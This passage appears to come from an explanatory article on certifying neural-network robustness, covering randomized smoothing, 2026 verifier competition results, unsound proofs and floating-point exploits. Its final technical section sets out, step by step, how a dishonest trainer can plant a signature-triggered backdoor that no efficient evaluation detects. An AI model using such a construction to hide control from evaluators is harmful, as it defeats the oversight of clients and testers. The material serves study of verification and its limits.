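
Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 0.5 and f returns "dog" for 90% of the noisy copies, the certified radius is 0.64.

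The two-class formula comes from finding the worst-case classifier. Moving the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. Among all classifiers that give "dog" for 90% of the original cloud, the one that loses the most "dog" answers has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. For that classifier, the probability of "dog" after the move is Φ(1.28 − d/σ), which stays above one half until d reaches 1.28σ. Every other classifier that meets the 90% condition does at least as well, so the guarantee holds for any such f.

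Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from p_A and p_B alone. The actual f may be far from the worst case consistent with those values, so an adversarial example need not lie just outside the radius.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it by sampling and uses a cautious lower limit. The certificate therefore holds only with a chosen confidence. If 10,000 noisy copies all give "dog", the lower limit on p_A at 99.9% confidence is 0.001 to the power of 1/10,000, or about 0.9993, and the radius is about 3.2σ. Ten times as many copies would increase the radius only to 3.8σ, even if f always answers "dog". If the program certifies 10,000 images at this confidence level, the expected number of false certificates is at most ten.

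The method requires no assumptions about f, so it works for large networks. Cohen and colleagues used it to certify ImageNet classifiers when no other certified defence could.

| Certified length of change | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows larger certified radii but makes the pictures harder to recognise, so clean accuracy falls. The certified changes are also small compared with those in the usual test. Moving every colour value of an ImageNet input by 4/255, the RobustBench limit, gives a change of Euclidean length 6.1. A certificate for length 0.5 covers such uniform changes only up to about a third of 1/255 per colour value.

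The guarantee applies only to g, not f, so anyone who wants it has to deploy g and run the network many times for every picture.

### Certified accuracy and network size in 2026

The competition report by Ladner and colleagues includes recent figures for CIFAR-10. The networks had gone through certified training, which resembles adversarial training but also tries to lower an upper limit on the loss, computed from bounds. Both network designs have seven layers, and one is wider. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of the 10,000 test images. The last column counts the images it certified plus those it could not decide in that time.

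| Network | Budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 72.62% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 74.61% |
| Standard | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 36.83% |
| Wide | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 35.92% |

The wide network may be more robust than the standard one at 2/255 because their brackets overlap, even though the standard network has a much higher certified accuracy. The wide network's 1,433 undecided images alone took more than 16 days of computing, so finding out by waiting longer would take a lot more computing.

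At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the standard network's robust accuracy is low and known to within 1.34 points. The best model on RobustBench keeps 73.71% under attack at the same budget, about twice as much, but its robust accuracy has no proven lower bound. Training for provability greatly reduces accuracy at this budget, to 57% even on clean inputs.

The 35.49% is probably not the record. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes methods based on Lipschitz constants as the clear leaders on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a network's scores can change as the input changes, so a large enough lead for the right class proves that no allowed perturbation can change the prediction.

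The competition's main track had 3,373 tasks, each consisting of a network, a condition to prove or refute, and a time limit. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, proving the condition in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. These totals are weak evidence about large networks, because nearly a third of the tasks use text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. The table shows some of the other tasks.

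| Task | Parameters | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Image networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Image network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The difficulty of proving robustness depends on more than the network's size. The transformers are tiny, but they contain functions that are harder to bound than ReLUs, and the organisers of that test had removed the images that a basic method could certify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network here, but some of its tasks allow the attacker to change only a single pixel.

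Verification can also find adversarial examples that an attack misses. One test used 60 tasks, some with counterexamples placed where PGD is unlikely to find them, following the approach of Zhou and colleagues. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that searches with PGD and then tries bound propagation, found none of these counterexamples. Vibecheck found 39 and α,β-CROWN found 45.

### When the proof itself is wrong

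A proof is only as reliable as the program that produces it, and verifiers are complicated programs. The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect result and gives 10 for a correct one. Even so, eight of the thirteen entries had at least one result in the main track that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate had 955, NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58 and α,β-CROWN had one. These are not all false proofs, because a tool also loses points if it reports a real violation but writes the counterexample incorrectly. Agate's developer mentions a late bug in the code that writes counterexamples.

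False proofs are harder to detect than false attacks. Anyone can check a supposed adversarial example by running the model on it, but the competition can refute a supposed proof only if someone produces a counterexample. In the vision transformer test, a verifier called ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 tasks, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may have an unusually good method for transformers, or some of its proofs may be wrong. The test's organisers warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers, because they had already removed nearly all images with known adversarial examples. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

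Some results reported as proofs of robustness are not meant to be proofs. For example, SobolBox samples the network's outputs, searches for extreme values and reports success if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these results unsound. They are failed attacks, so they are as doubtful as any others.

Rounding is another source of error. Most proofs treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, but computers round after every operation, and the result can depend on the order of the operations. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the sum in brackets rounds to 100,000,000, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. A network that includes this calculation may therefore return 0 even though a correct proof that assumes exact arithmetic gives 1.

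Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit floating-point rounding error in verification. They found inputs to an already trained network that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results. They propose that verifiers either model rounding exactly or leave a safe margin for it.

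The competition's scoring faced the same difficulty. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the limits, so one verifier could prove a condition, another could refute it, and both could count as right. In 2026 the input had to satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers recomputed every output with one fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues accept that borderline cases may still give different results on another system. This matters little for an image whose correct class leads by a wide margin, but more when the proof holds only narrowly or the deployed model runs on different hardware from the verified one.

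### Models that no efficient test can expose

Some models are designed to defeat every practical evaluation. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, considers a dishonest company that trains a model for a client and builds in a backdoor, a secret way to control the model's answers.

One construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone can check the signature, but without the key nobody can forge one in a feasible amount of time. The company could proceed like this:

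1. Train a robust classifier.
2. Add a step that reads a message and a signature from the faintest digits of the input's values.
3. Return a wrong answer if the signature is valid, and the classifier's normal answer otherwise.

The company can now turn any picture into an adversarial example by writing a valid signature into digits that nobody can see. An evaluator without the key will practically never find a valid signature. If the original classifier had a robust accuracy of 70%, an evaluator using any feasible attack that works by sending inputs and reading answers would still measure about 70%, even though the true figure is 0% because every input has an adversarial example.

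An evaluator who can read the code would notice the signature check. For models that learn from randomly generated features, Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give a stronger construction that stays hidden even from someone who has all the parameters and the training data. The company only has to tamper with the random numbers.

This also limits verifiers. An efficient and sound verifier could never certify the version of such a model with the backdoor, because no true proof of its robustness exists. If it could certify the version without the backdoor, its results would distinguish the two. So if the two versions are indistinguishable, the verifier must almost always fail on the version without the backdoor too. The client can avoid this limit by changing the model. Smoothing, for instance, adds noise that would almost certainly scramble a signature hidden in an input's least significant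 digits, but the client then uses a different classifier from the one the company delivered.

The result depends on standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer who plants the backdoor deliberately, and evaluators with limited computing power. The stronger version also covers only particular learning methods. The result rules out a general argument that a good enough attack must eventually expose any model that is not robust. It does not show that ordinary training produces hidden weaknesses of this kind, or how often an attack on an honestly trained network misses a weakness.

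### What the guarantee covers

A certificate applies to one input, one model and one set of changes. Certified accuracy on a test set estimates how often new images would get a certificate, but each new image needs its own proof. A certified answer can also be wrong, as it was for the mislabelled images of Jung and Szyller.

Verifiers can handle more than small pixel changes. One competition test covers camera movement in indoor scenes, and α,β-CROWN settled 99 of its 100 tasks. But the movements are tiny, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees, and a camera on a moving robot will exceed them immediately. Another test covers sheared handwritten digits, but the guarantee applies only to distorted images that a particular generative model can produce.

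Text is harder still. The small text classifiers in the competition detect, for example, when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. Each test uses the smallest box that contains the lists for a set of rewordings of one sentence, and the verifier has to prove that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in that box. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662.

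A proof does not cover a new rewording that falls outside the certified box. A counterexample inside a box is a list of numbers that may not correspond to any sentence. Nobody knows how to define such a box for a chatbot that must withstand any prompt.
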